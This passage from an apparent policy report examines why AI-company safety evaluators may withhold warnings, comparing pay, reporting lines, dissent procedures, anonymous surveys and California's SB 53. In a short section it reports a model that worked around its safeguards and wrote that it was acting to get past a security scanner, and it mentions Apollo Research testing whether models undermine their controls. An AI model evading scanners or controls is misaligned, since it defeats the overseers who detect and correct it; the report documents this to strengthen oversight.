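Safety findings can also be dangerous in the wrong hands. An evaluator's report on how a model helped plan a biological attack might help an attacker, and a description of an unfixed security flaw certainly would.

Some employees had wanted OpenAI to be stricter about security. Five people told the reporters that staff had been warning leaders and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work in separate, restricted repositories. Some of the staff who complained thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about fixing the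 problem. By the employees' account, this was another case in which leaders overruled warnings, rather than one in which the warnings were softened before reaching them.

In August 2026, the OpenAI executive in charge of product development moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the reporters' sources.

### Why colleagues may keep quiet whichever account is right

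An evaluator who still works at OpenAI can become more cautious about reporting danger without believing the three researchers. Under the decision rule from the economic models, an evaluator who loses 5 by sending a red will report any danger that seems at least 16 per cent likely. Suppose that this person would lose another 150 if dismissed, and that sending a red raises the chance of dismissal by 20 percentage points if the researchers are right about OpenAI but has no effect on it if the company is right.

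An evaluator who thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that the researchers are right still faces an extra 5 per cent risk of dismissal. That risk adds 7.5 to the expected loss from giving a red rating and raises the threshold for reporting a danger to 24 per cent. So an evaluator who thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth may still keep quiet about a danger that looks 20 per cent likely.

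OpenAI's own account could also deter people. Colleagues who accept it know that three researchers lost their jobs over information rules, but not which actions broke them. The safest response is to avoid anything similar, perhaps by turning down a call with METR or leaving the details of a test out of a shared document. The company might want staff to be more careful with METR, but staff who leave out details have begun to soften their findings.

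Korbak and colleagues wrote that people they used to work with had become afraid to speak. Their account is weaker evidence than a confidential survey would be because, although they know those people well, they had already left the company and were defending their own conduct. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what the three did, though that might expose the information it says it was protecting.

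### Resigning in public

On 7 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on social media. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken the stakes to heart, while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first".

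Two safety team leaders at Anthropic then supported parts of his account without leaving their jobs, Nolan reported. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

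These posts are evidence that not everyone at an AI company is too frightened to talk. Both men publicly contradicted the reassuring picture a company might want to present shortly before a listing. But they were senior, and they wrote about AI in general. A junior evaluator who wants to stop one release has to criticise a particular team's work and disrupt its schedule.

Will DePue, a researcher who was critical of OpenAI's priorities, resigned from the company in April 2026. DePue has written that leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense. It would be a guess to say that DePue resigned for this reason.

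A resignation can draw far more attention than an internal report, but the company also loses someone who might have given the next warning. Coxon urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions instead of continuing to work without objecting. If enough of them did this together and stayed in their jobs, they might have more influence over a launch than people who had already left.

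### The July letter

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter asking for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signers included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Many of the signers presumably owned shares in the companies that a slowdown would affect.

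The letter makes it hard to argue that equity generally keeps staff from speaking up. If staff cared only about the share price, few would have signed it in the year their employers were preparing to go public.

But signing was probably much safer than sending a red, because dismissing 394 people would cripple a company's research and dismissing one evaluator would not. Some executives also supported what the letter asked for. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later said that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies.

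The financial effect would also differ, because if every company slows down together, none falls behind, whereas a red status delays one company while its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. An employee there could sign the letter without disagreeing with company policy, but could hardly delay a launch without disagreeing with that policy.

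Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the letter made popular. She lost her job about two months later, but neither she nor OpenAI has said the letter was the reason.

### Does demand for safety researchers make it cheaper to speak?

A researcher who can easily find another job has less to fear from dismissal. The careers in this section suggest that safety researchers often change employers. Before joining OpenAI's safety staff, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni at the testing organisation Apollo Research, and Wang at the British government's AI Security Institute. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic.

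In the worked example, a good alternative job might reduce the loss from dismissal from 150 to 50. The threshold for the evaluator who partly believes the researchers would then fall from 24 to 18 per cent, reversing most of its earlier rise. Demand for evaluators can also help before anyone is dismissed, because a manager who would struggle to replace an evaluator has a reason to keep that person happy. Andrew Freedman of Fathom described this kind of influence when he said that more researchers would have left OpenAI without its August pause.

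The protection is probably incomplete. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and each has its own secrets, so it is especially damaging for a former employer to say that someone "mishandled sensitive information". A nonprofit may be glad to hire the same person but cannot offer shares that might be worth millions. Evaluators on American work visas tied to their employer can have as little as 60 days to find a new sponsor after their job ends.

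A new job also does not bring back influence over the old company's models. Some of the employees Gladstone AI interviewed in 2024 feared losing that influence if they went public. Strong demand for safety staff may even make it too easy to leave. If the most worried evaluators keep finding work elsewhere, the people left to test the next model will be those who were least inclined to object to the last one.

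## Pay, reporting lines and dissent procedures that protect the reporter

An AI company has little influence over how easily its evaluators could find another job, but it decides how to pay them, who can dismiss them and what happens to their reports. Banks, NASA, the US nuclear regulator and a clothing manufacturer have all tried ways to make it easier for staff to report bad news. A randomised experiment supports one of these methods, while others have little support beyond common sense.

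### Paying control staff separately

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, published advice on pay at banks. Its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009) recommends that the pay of staff who check risk should not depend on the business they oversee and should reflect the importance of their job. An AI company following this advice would give its evaluators no launch bonus, but would pay them enough that they could earn well without joining a product team. That lowers *c* in the decision rule, the evaluator's loss from sending a red.

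Equity is harder to deal with. A company could pay its evaluators only in cash, but few of them would welcome that shortly before the company goes public. It might do better to let their shares vest quickly but make them wait several years to sell. Managers then couldn't take the shares away by firing an evaluator, and the evaluator would lose money if a dangerous release later lowered the share price.

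The usual remedies for executives are deferral, or paying a bonus years after the work, and clawback, or taking it back if a risk turns out badly. The Financial Stability Board suggested that banks defer 40 to 60 per cent of senior executives' variable pay for at least three years. APRA, the Australian regulator that investigated Commonwealth Bank, went further in its pay standard, CPS 511, which took effect for the largest banks in 2023. Their chief executives must wait up to six years for 60 per cent of their variable pay, and the bank must be able to reclaim it for at least two years afterwards. The standard also requires banks to give material weight to non-financial measures.

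Deferring executives' pay helps an evaluator only indirectly. An executive who could lose money in four years has more reason to welcome a warning now, and perhaps less reason to resent whoever sent it. But the loan officers in Cole, Kanz and Klapper's experiment responded less to delayed payments, and executives may do the same. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modelled how banks would respond to such rules and found that moderate deferral could make managers more careful in some conditions, but that very strict requirements would backfire.

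Commonwealth Bank had the power to cut bonuses over risk but seldom used it, which suggests that clawback should not depend on a manager's willingness to apply it. A rule that automatically cancels part of a bonus, unless the board records a reason to pay it, would spare directors from having to single out a colleague.

In March 2024, two months after the door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft, Boeing told non-union staff in its commercial aircraft division that safety and quality would determine 60 per cent of their annual bonus. Financial results had previously determined 75 per cent. The change came alongside many others and under close FAA supervision, so its effect is difficult to isolate.

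A safety bonus can also discourage reporting if it rewards having few reported problems. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed bonuses for low injury rates and found little research on their effects, but several experts linked such schemes to workers reporting fewer injuries. An AI company that paid its safety team for a year without serious findings would discourage reporting in the same way. Paying for accurate tests, as the researchers in Gujarat did, avoids this problem where a second team can repeat the work.

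Evaluators on flat pay might be too cautious and ask for another month of tests every time, because a delay doesn't reduce their pay. But they don't have the final say, and executives who want to launch can ask what the extra month would reveal. Executives can question an unnecessary request more easily than they can discover a concern that an evaluator had a financial reason to withhold.

### A risk head whom the chief executive cannot dismiss

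Separate pay is of limited use if the head of safety can be fired for defending an evaluator's report. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that a bank's board approve any dismissal of its chief risk officer, and that the bank announce the departure publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The US Federal Reserve requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

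Such a rule lowers the head of safety's risk of retaliation and can also shorten the route to the directors. If the head of safety in the invented company took warnings straight to the board, the warnings would pass through two layers instead of four, and the evaluator would have a better reason to send them.

Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, did not have this protection. He said he had warned that the bank's sales culture was a danger. The chief executive dismissed him in 2004, and the bank needed a rescue four years later. KPMG, the bank's auditor, investigated Moore's allegations and rejected them, so the dismissal may not have been retaliation. Still, other risk staff could see that the chief executive had the power to remove the person responsible for checking how the bank grew.

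*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored large American banks on the strength of their risk management, using measures such as whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with less exposure to extreme losses the next year.

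A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and make safer loans, so the officer may not be the reason the loans are safer. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time. This accounts for lasting differences between banks but not for changes within a bank, such as a new chief executive who both promotes the risk officer and sells the riskiest business. Their score also measures the officer's standing and pay more than protection from dismissal.

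*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that shareholders lost less in banks whose risk officer reported to the board than in banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. As evidence of cause, this result has the same weakness as the other study's, and share prices are only a rough measure of whether anybody heard a warning. Together, the two studies make it plausible that the reporting line matters, but neither shows how much.

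A head of safety who answers only to directors could become an outsider who learns about launches late and has little influence over how colleagues build the product. The Federal Reserve's double reporting line is a sensible answer, because the officer stays in the executives' meetings but can also speak directly to the board. The officer still has to be willing to do so, and Wells Fargo's chief risk officer, who could go to the board, waited more than a year. Protecting the head of safety also doesn't help an evaluator whose conflict is with that person.

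### Dissent that travels in writing

NASA's management rules give staff three choices when a decision is made: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or formally dissent. If someone dissents, the two sides write a joint paper that sets out the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. This puts the dissenter's case, in their own words, before a more senior manager, who decides and explains the decision to the dissenter. The dissenter can appeal, as far as NASA's administrator.

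The procedure mainly prevents softening, because a manager who disagrees cannot be the only one to summarise the other side. It should also lower *c* a little, because using an official form the employer provides is less awkward for an engineer than interrupting a meeting about the launch date.

NASA protects people who object through what it calls technical authority. The board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 recommended that people independent of the shuttle programme control its technical requirements and any waivers. NASA now gives engineers, safety specialists and medical staff separate lines of authority, and pays for their work outside the budgets of the projects they check, so a project manager can't save money by cutting the person who objects.

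In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both went on record against launching the shuttle Discovery on NASA's second shuttle flight since the Columbia disaster. They objected because foam might break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Their objections reached the administrator, Michael Griffin, who overruled them because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam did hit the shuttle. Scolese and O'Connor accepted his decision and did not appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

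Griffin knew who disagreed and why when he made his decision, unlike the officials who approved the Challenger launch. Both dissenters kept their jobs, and Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year. But they were among the most senior people in the agency, and everyone there remembered Columbia. A junior engineer who dissented when there had been no recent disaster might have been treated differently.

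The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar system for its own staff, called the differing professional opinions programme. An employee submits an objection in writing, and a panel of three reviews it, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. The commission can publish the case if the employee agrees.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand an earthquake on nearby faults. The commission rejected his objection in 2014 and later rejected his appeal, but it gave him a technical answer that outsiders could also read and criticise.

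In a 2018 internal study of reprisal and chilling effects, however, some commission staff who had raised differing views through the programme believed that doing so had harmed their careers, and others had concluded that speaking up was unwise. These beliefs are hard to verify, because a disappointing appraisal may have nothing to do with the objection. But Burris found the same kind of quiet penalty in his experiments, and a dissent procedure does not stop a manager from giving someone a lower rating.

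Dissent procedures can also be too slow. A review panel needs months, and the evaluator in the invented case has nine days. A company can deliver a dissent to the people making the decision before the dispute is settled. The nuclear regulator does this with a second procedure, for documents that are still in draft. A staff member who will not agree to a draft writes down the reasons, and these stay with the document as it goes up for signature. An AI company could require every release paper to include the evaluators' result and recommendation in their own words, followed by the managers' reply. In the invented case, this would have added half a page and shown the directors the "11 of 40" result.

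### Surveys that hide the answer

Some people will not put their name on a written dissent. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) tested a survey that protects its respondents by deliberately recording some false answers. The survey applies Chassang and Padró i Miquel's earlier theory of noisy reporting.

Researchers telephoned more than 2,000 employees of a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh and asked whether their managers had threatened or harassed them. They asked some workers ordinary questions and told others, chosen at random, that the computer would record a certain share of answers as "yes" whatever the worker said. A manager who saw the records could not tell a real complaint from one the computer had added. The researchers knew how many answers the computer had changed on average, so they could still estimate the true number of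 complaints.

| Workers reporting | Ordinary question | With added false answers, after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | about 7% |

The ordinary survey had missed most of the physical and sexual harassment that workers were willing to report under better protection. Two gentler methods, building rapport with the worker and leaving the team's name out of the record, made no significant difference. Many employers rely on these methods when they promise a friendly, confidential staff survey.

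This is the strongest evidence for any of the five protections, because only chance determined which workers got which question. It applies directly to the retaliation part of *c*. The workers were reporting abuse rather than a technical risk, and they had far less power than an AI researcher, so the size of the effect may be different for AI researchers.

An AI company could ask its safety staff whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding in the past six months. Suppose it has 60 safety staff, 15 of them felt pressure and say so, and a computer changes a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes" at random. The board would see about 24 "yes" answers, nine of them produced by chance. It could estimate how many people felt pressure by subtracting the 12 "yes" answers expected if nobody had, then dividing by 0.8, which gives 15.

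In a group this small, the estimate depends partly on chance. The computer could easily change six or twelve answers instead of nine, which would put the board's estimate anywhere from 11 to 19. That is accurate enough to show a serious problem, but not to compare two teams of six. The survey can show that warnings are being lost, but not which model is dangerous. If warnings are being lost, directors can ask for the original test reports, picking some at random so that nobody can work out who complained.

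### Deciding the response before the test

A company can make reporting a red less personal by agreeing beforehand on what result will stop a release. An evaluator who reports that a model scored above the limit is then closer to reading a thermometer than to accusing colleagues of recklessness. This lowers both *c* and *f* (the extra penalty for a false alarm), because the company chose the limit and the evaluator only applied it.

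Each American nuclear plant has a licence listing the conditions it needs for safe operation, such as a minimum number of working pumps. When a condition is not met, federal rules require the operator to shut the reactor down or follow a remedy the licence allows. An engineer who reports a broken pump may still be unpopular, but does not have to persuade anyone that the reactor should stop.

Whether a model is released by default matters as much as the limit. When a company must show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, an unfinished test counts against the launch, so the people who want the launch have a reason to get the test done. They lack that reason when the model may be released unless someone proves it dangerous, because an unfinished test then counts in favour of the launch.

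OpenAI applied this default to Astra. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites preliminary evidence about the model as one reason for the August pause. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

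People can evade fixed limits by ignoring them, as Credit Suisse's prime services unit did, or by changing them when a model comes close to exceeding them. A board can make both harder by requiring its own approval for exceptions and by publishing any change to a limit with the reason for it.

A threshold also covers only the dangers somebody thought of. An evaluator who notices something strange that no test measures still has to make a personal objection, and this may be harder than it would be without thresholds, because colleagues can point out that the model passed every test. A company that relies on thresholds therefore still needs a route for written dissent.

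### False alarms and defensive reporting

Every protection described so far makes it easier to report danger, whether or not the danger is real. A false alarm can delay a useful product, waste weeks of other people's work and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

Automatic limits can produce many false alarms. Suppose a company runs 20 separate tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a safe model. If any single failure stops the release, the company would hold back 64 per cent of safe models. If it repeats each failed test and stops only when the model fails twice, that figure falls to about 5 per cent. But repeating tests also makes the company more likely to miss a real danger, because a test that catches it 90 per cent of the time would catch it twice in a row only 81 per cent of the time. For the most severe dangers, a company may reasonably accept more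 false alarms and stop at the first failure while it investigates.

Defensive reporting is different, because the reporter doesn't much believe the warning but sends it to avoid blame if something later goes wrong. Banks, for example, must tell the authorities about transactions that might be money laundering, and face fines if they fail to. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) showed that when the fines are too high, banks report transactions they find less and less suspicious, until investigators cannot pick out the serious cases. He thought the American evidence fitted this account.

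Suppose 10 of an AI company's 100 releases are dangerous, and its evaluators send red reports on all 10 and on 10 safe ones. Half the red reports are correct, so executives have good reason to read them. If the company then starts punishing evaluators for missed dangers, and they send red reports on 40 safe releases instead of 10, four in five red reports will be wrong. Executives who start skimming them would be acting much like Tolstedt's team at Wells Fargo, which mistook regional leaders' objections for excuses, except that the executives would usually be right to doubt a red report.

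Takáts suggested lower fines and a small charge for each report. An AI company could similarly not punish honest misses and ask for slightly more work with each red rating, such as an estimate of how likely a larger test is to confirm the problem. An evaluator who writes "15 per cent" gives a useful warning without claiming certainty. Over a few years the company would learn whose estimates to trust, and an evaluator with a good record would have less to fear from being wrong once.

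Wrongly delaying a safe model is also easier to correct than releasing a dangerous one. A two-week delay is expensive, but the company can still release the model afterwards. A dangerous model may be impossible to recall, especially if its weights are available to download. That is a reason to tolerate a fair number of false alarms, while still taking into account the losses they cause.

### What AI companies have promised their staff

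In their study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored several of these protections separately. The following table gives the scores of five frontier companies, where 100 per cent would mean that the company had committed to everything the researchers looked for:

| | Protecting staff who speak up | Rules for deciding on a release | Executive risk officer | Board risk committee | All risk governance |
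|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 75% | 0% | 90% | 35% |
| xAI | 75% | 10% | 0% | 10% or less | 16% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 75% | 0% | 10% or less | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 50% or more | 0% | 10% or less | 12% |

No company did well in every column. An evaluator at xAI had a written promise of protection but only vague rules on what a warning should lead to. Meta's framework had fairly clear rules for a decision but little to protect the person whose report would trigger them. Larger companies did not always score higher. G42, a smaller developer from the United Arab Emirates, scored 38 per cent for risk governance, above every company in the table except Anthropic.

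The scores predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and leave out promises that companies made in other documents. OpenAI scored 25 per cent for speaking up because its framework contains no promise against retaliation, but the company had published a separate whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

Stelling and colleagues also found that written promises can weaken without much notice. In February 2025 xAI committed to telling law enforcement immediately about certain threats, but by August it had changed the wording to "we may notify". Google DeepMind changed its framework from saying it would update its safety cases to saying it may do so if necessary. Evaluators would find it hard to rely on a rule that their employer can weaken in this way between two launches.

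### Anthropic's reporting channel

Anthropic has the most detailed internal channel of the five companies. According to Anthropic, staff have three ways to raise safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its safety commitments. The anonymous channel runs on software from an outside firm, NAVEX.

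Anthropic's reporting channel has improved within a year. *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes a system in which reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concerned that officer. In March 2026 Anthropic announced more recipients and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a violation may be willing to ask about it but not to file a report.

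Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, lets staff choose who receives their report, and the options include at least one executive who does not report to the scaling officer. This matters because the scaling officer also approves releases and might otherwise have to investigate a complaint about their own decision. If a report concerns that officer, one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises to investigate each report, protect the reporter from retaliation and tell the board every quarter about all reports, whether or not it found them justified. It must tell the board promptly about any justified report that involves a material safety risk.

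These are good rules for reporting that the company has broken its policy, but an evaluator may think a release is dangerous even though it breaks no rule. That has become more likely since Anthropic separated what it thinks the whole industry should do from what it promises to do alone. It promises to delay if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but when competitors are close behind, releasing an equally dangerous model might not break any rule.

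Such an evaluator can still comment on the draft Risk Report, but Anthropic does not publish one with every new model. It promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has assessed. For other releases, the evaluator's objection may wait until the model is in use.

Outside checks on the system are limited. Anthropic commissions a yearly review of whether it followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. These reviewers can publish criticism of the company's conduct as long as they keep its secrets.

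### OpenAI's stages and safety cases

OpenAI has put more of its effort into the fifth protection, fixed conditions for going ahead. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. For research work, the model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

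An automatic stop removes the reporter's decision for that one danger. In June, the on-call staff had to judge whether an alert justified interrupting an evaluation, and they let the evaluation run. Under the new system, an agent that reached the internet would trigger the stop, and nobody would have to defend the stop to colleagues. Instead, staff who wanted to restart the work would have to justify doing so.

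Safety cases could have the same effect on less measurable dangers, because the team that wants to proceed has to argue that it is safe to do so. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated in September that the company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that rewards a model for success. But the company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. An evaluator asked to challenge a safety case would also need protection, because finding a flaw in a colleague's argument the week before a launch is another way of reporting that the system is not safe to release.

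The Safety Advisory Group sits above these reviews. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90 per cent as an advisory committee, but gave OpenAI only 50 per cent for the ability to challenge managers, because the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. The board's safety committee can reverse a decision only if it knows the decision was made.

### Signs that anyone uses the channels

In December 2025, AIWI found that four of six major AI companies (Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral) had not published their whistleblowing policies or had published only fragments. None of the six regularly published how many reports it received or what happened to the people who made them. AIWI would like companies to publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied the reporters were. Anthropic has informally given METR some information about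 how its whistleblowing channel is used.

A company with no reports might have no problems, or its staff might be too frightened to report them. A high share of anonymous reports suggests that people use the channel but do not trust their managers. The most informative figure might be how many people sent a second report after seeing what happened to their first.

AIWI also cites American securities cases in which 95 per cent of the people who suffered documented retaliation had first reported inside their company. A large majority is expected, because about 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers also started internally. An employer can also more easily punish someone who has told it about a problem than someone who has quietly told a regulator. The remaining gap suggests that reporting internally carries some extra danger, but the two groups are too different to measure it.

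There is better evidence that companies sometimes act on their own findings. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several ways it had not followed its safety policy exactly. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The delay had given staff time to do better work, so the company lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The change may have been right, and it eased a deadline for the safety team, but it also loosened a safety rule the company had just failed to meet.

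OpenAI has described pausing staff use of a new model after incidents in which the model worked around its safeguards. In one case, the model wrote explicitly that it was acting to get past a security scanner. OpenAI then rebuilt the safeguards to check the whole sequence of a model's actions instead of each action separately. A person or a monitor must have flagged the incidents, which led to the pause. OpenAI has not said who sent the warning, whether anyone opposed it, or how the sender has fared since.

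### Outsiders working inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside groups that will examine its safety work from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on resolving disputes, declaring conflicts of interest and talking to employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at the company for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.

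The programme could give evaluators outside support if Apollo Research finds the same problem they raised. It could also give managers less reason to soften the summary, because they would know that outsiders may read the original test results. Stelling and colleagues examined the twelve companies' frameworks and found that none promised not to interfere with outside findings. OpenAI has now partly made that commitment. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but may not request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

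Employees' statements to the assessors get less protection. Apollo Research cannot publish information from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal. The rule protects the company from rumours and honest mistakes. But to ask for confirmation, the assessors presumably have to tell OpenAI what they heard, which in a small team could reveal the source. An evaluator would be safer pointing the assessors to a document, such as the first draft of a report that managers later changed.

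The access is also narrower than Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many AI safety researchers said the programme fell far short of his promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but the possibility of another could make an assessor slower to criticise.

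## Whistleblower law and channels outside the company

An evaluator who talks to an outside assessor relies on terms that the employer agreed to and may later change. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has also given some AI safety staff in California legal rights that their employer cannot withdraw. Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier asked a group of experts for advice on AI policy. In their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) named whistleblower protection as one of the main ways to learn what AI companies know.

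### Who can use California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for certain disclosures or use a contract to prevent those disclosures. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as deaths caused by a company losing control of a model.

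A safety evaluator clearly fits that description, but a product engineer who comes across the same test result probably does not, and neither does a contractor. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. A former xAI engineer has sued in a California court, alleging that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety and bias in its chatbot (Law360, *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*). An engineer who relied on SB 53 would first have to show that managing such risks was part of the job. Everyone else can use California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking but not reports of danger alone.

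A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things, the first being that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. An evaluator's finding that a model could help someone poison 40 people would not meet this threshold.

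An evaluator can also report that the company has broken SB 53 itself. The law requires a developer with revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so an evaluator can report a release that breaches the framework without having to show any danger. The state's attorney general can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Companies therefore have a reason to write vague frameworks, which leave less to breach. They can also change a framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

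SB 53 protects covered employees who take their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to outside groups such as METR. OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals involved this kind of contact.

### What the directors must receive

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Anyone who uses it in good faith is entitled to a monthly update on the investigation and the company's actions. At least once a quarter, the company must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out any officer or director accused in the disclosure.

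If the evaluator in the invented case had also reported the 11 bad runs through the anonymous channel, the company would have had to share the disclosure with the directors. The head of safety could still have rated the model amber, but the directors would have had a second account to compare with the slide.

A manager can still soften the ordinary test report, because the duty to share covers only what staff file through the channel. SB 53 also does not explicitly require that directors receive the original wording, so a company might send them a summary or put the disclosure at the back of a long board pack. A manager may add a reply arguing that the test was faulty, which is legitimate if directors can read both sides.

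The largest gap is timing. If an evaluator files a disclosure nine days before a launch, at a random point in the quarter, the next quarterly update has only about a one in ten chance of reaching the directors before the launch. A company could easily close this gap by sending the board any disclosure about a pending release before it approves the release.

### Proving retaliation

An evaluator who sues under SB 53 must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons.

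A recent dispute shows why the burden of proof matters. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that the objections had nothing to do with it. The executive denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and under SB 53's standard of proof, much of that uncertainty would count against the company. But SB 53 might not apply, because a child-safety concern would rarely involve the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

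Under SB 53, a judge can act before the trial, for instance by ordering a company to reinstate an employee, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, but the law sets no amount for lost pay or shares and offers no reward. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the result but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights.

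In August 2026, ten days before the legislature's session ended, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had opposed, to models still in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face breach had not triggered any duty to disclose. OpenAI's request concerned how companies monitor their models, so it would not have widened the group of employees who can report. The AI bills that Newsom did sign include a system of independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

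It is too early to judge how well SB 53 protects staff. The attorney general must publish anonymised figures on employees' reports every year from January 2027, which should give the first indication of how many people have used the law.

### Europe's broader definition of a breach

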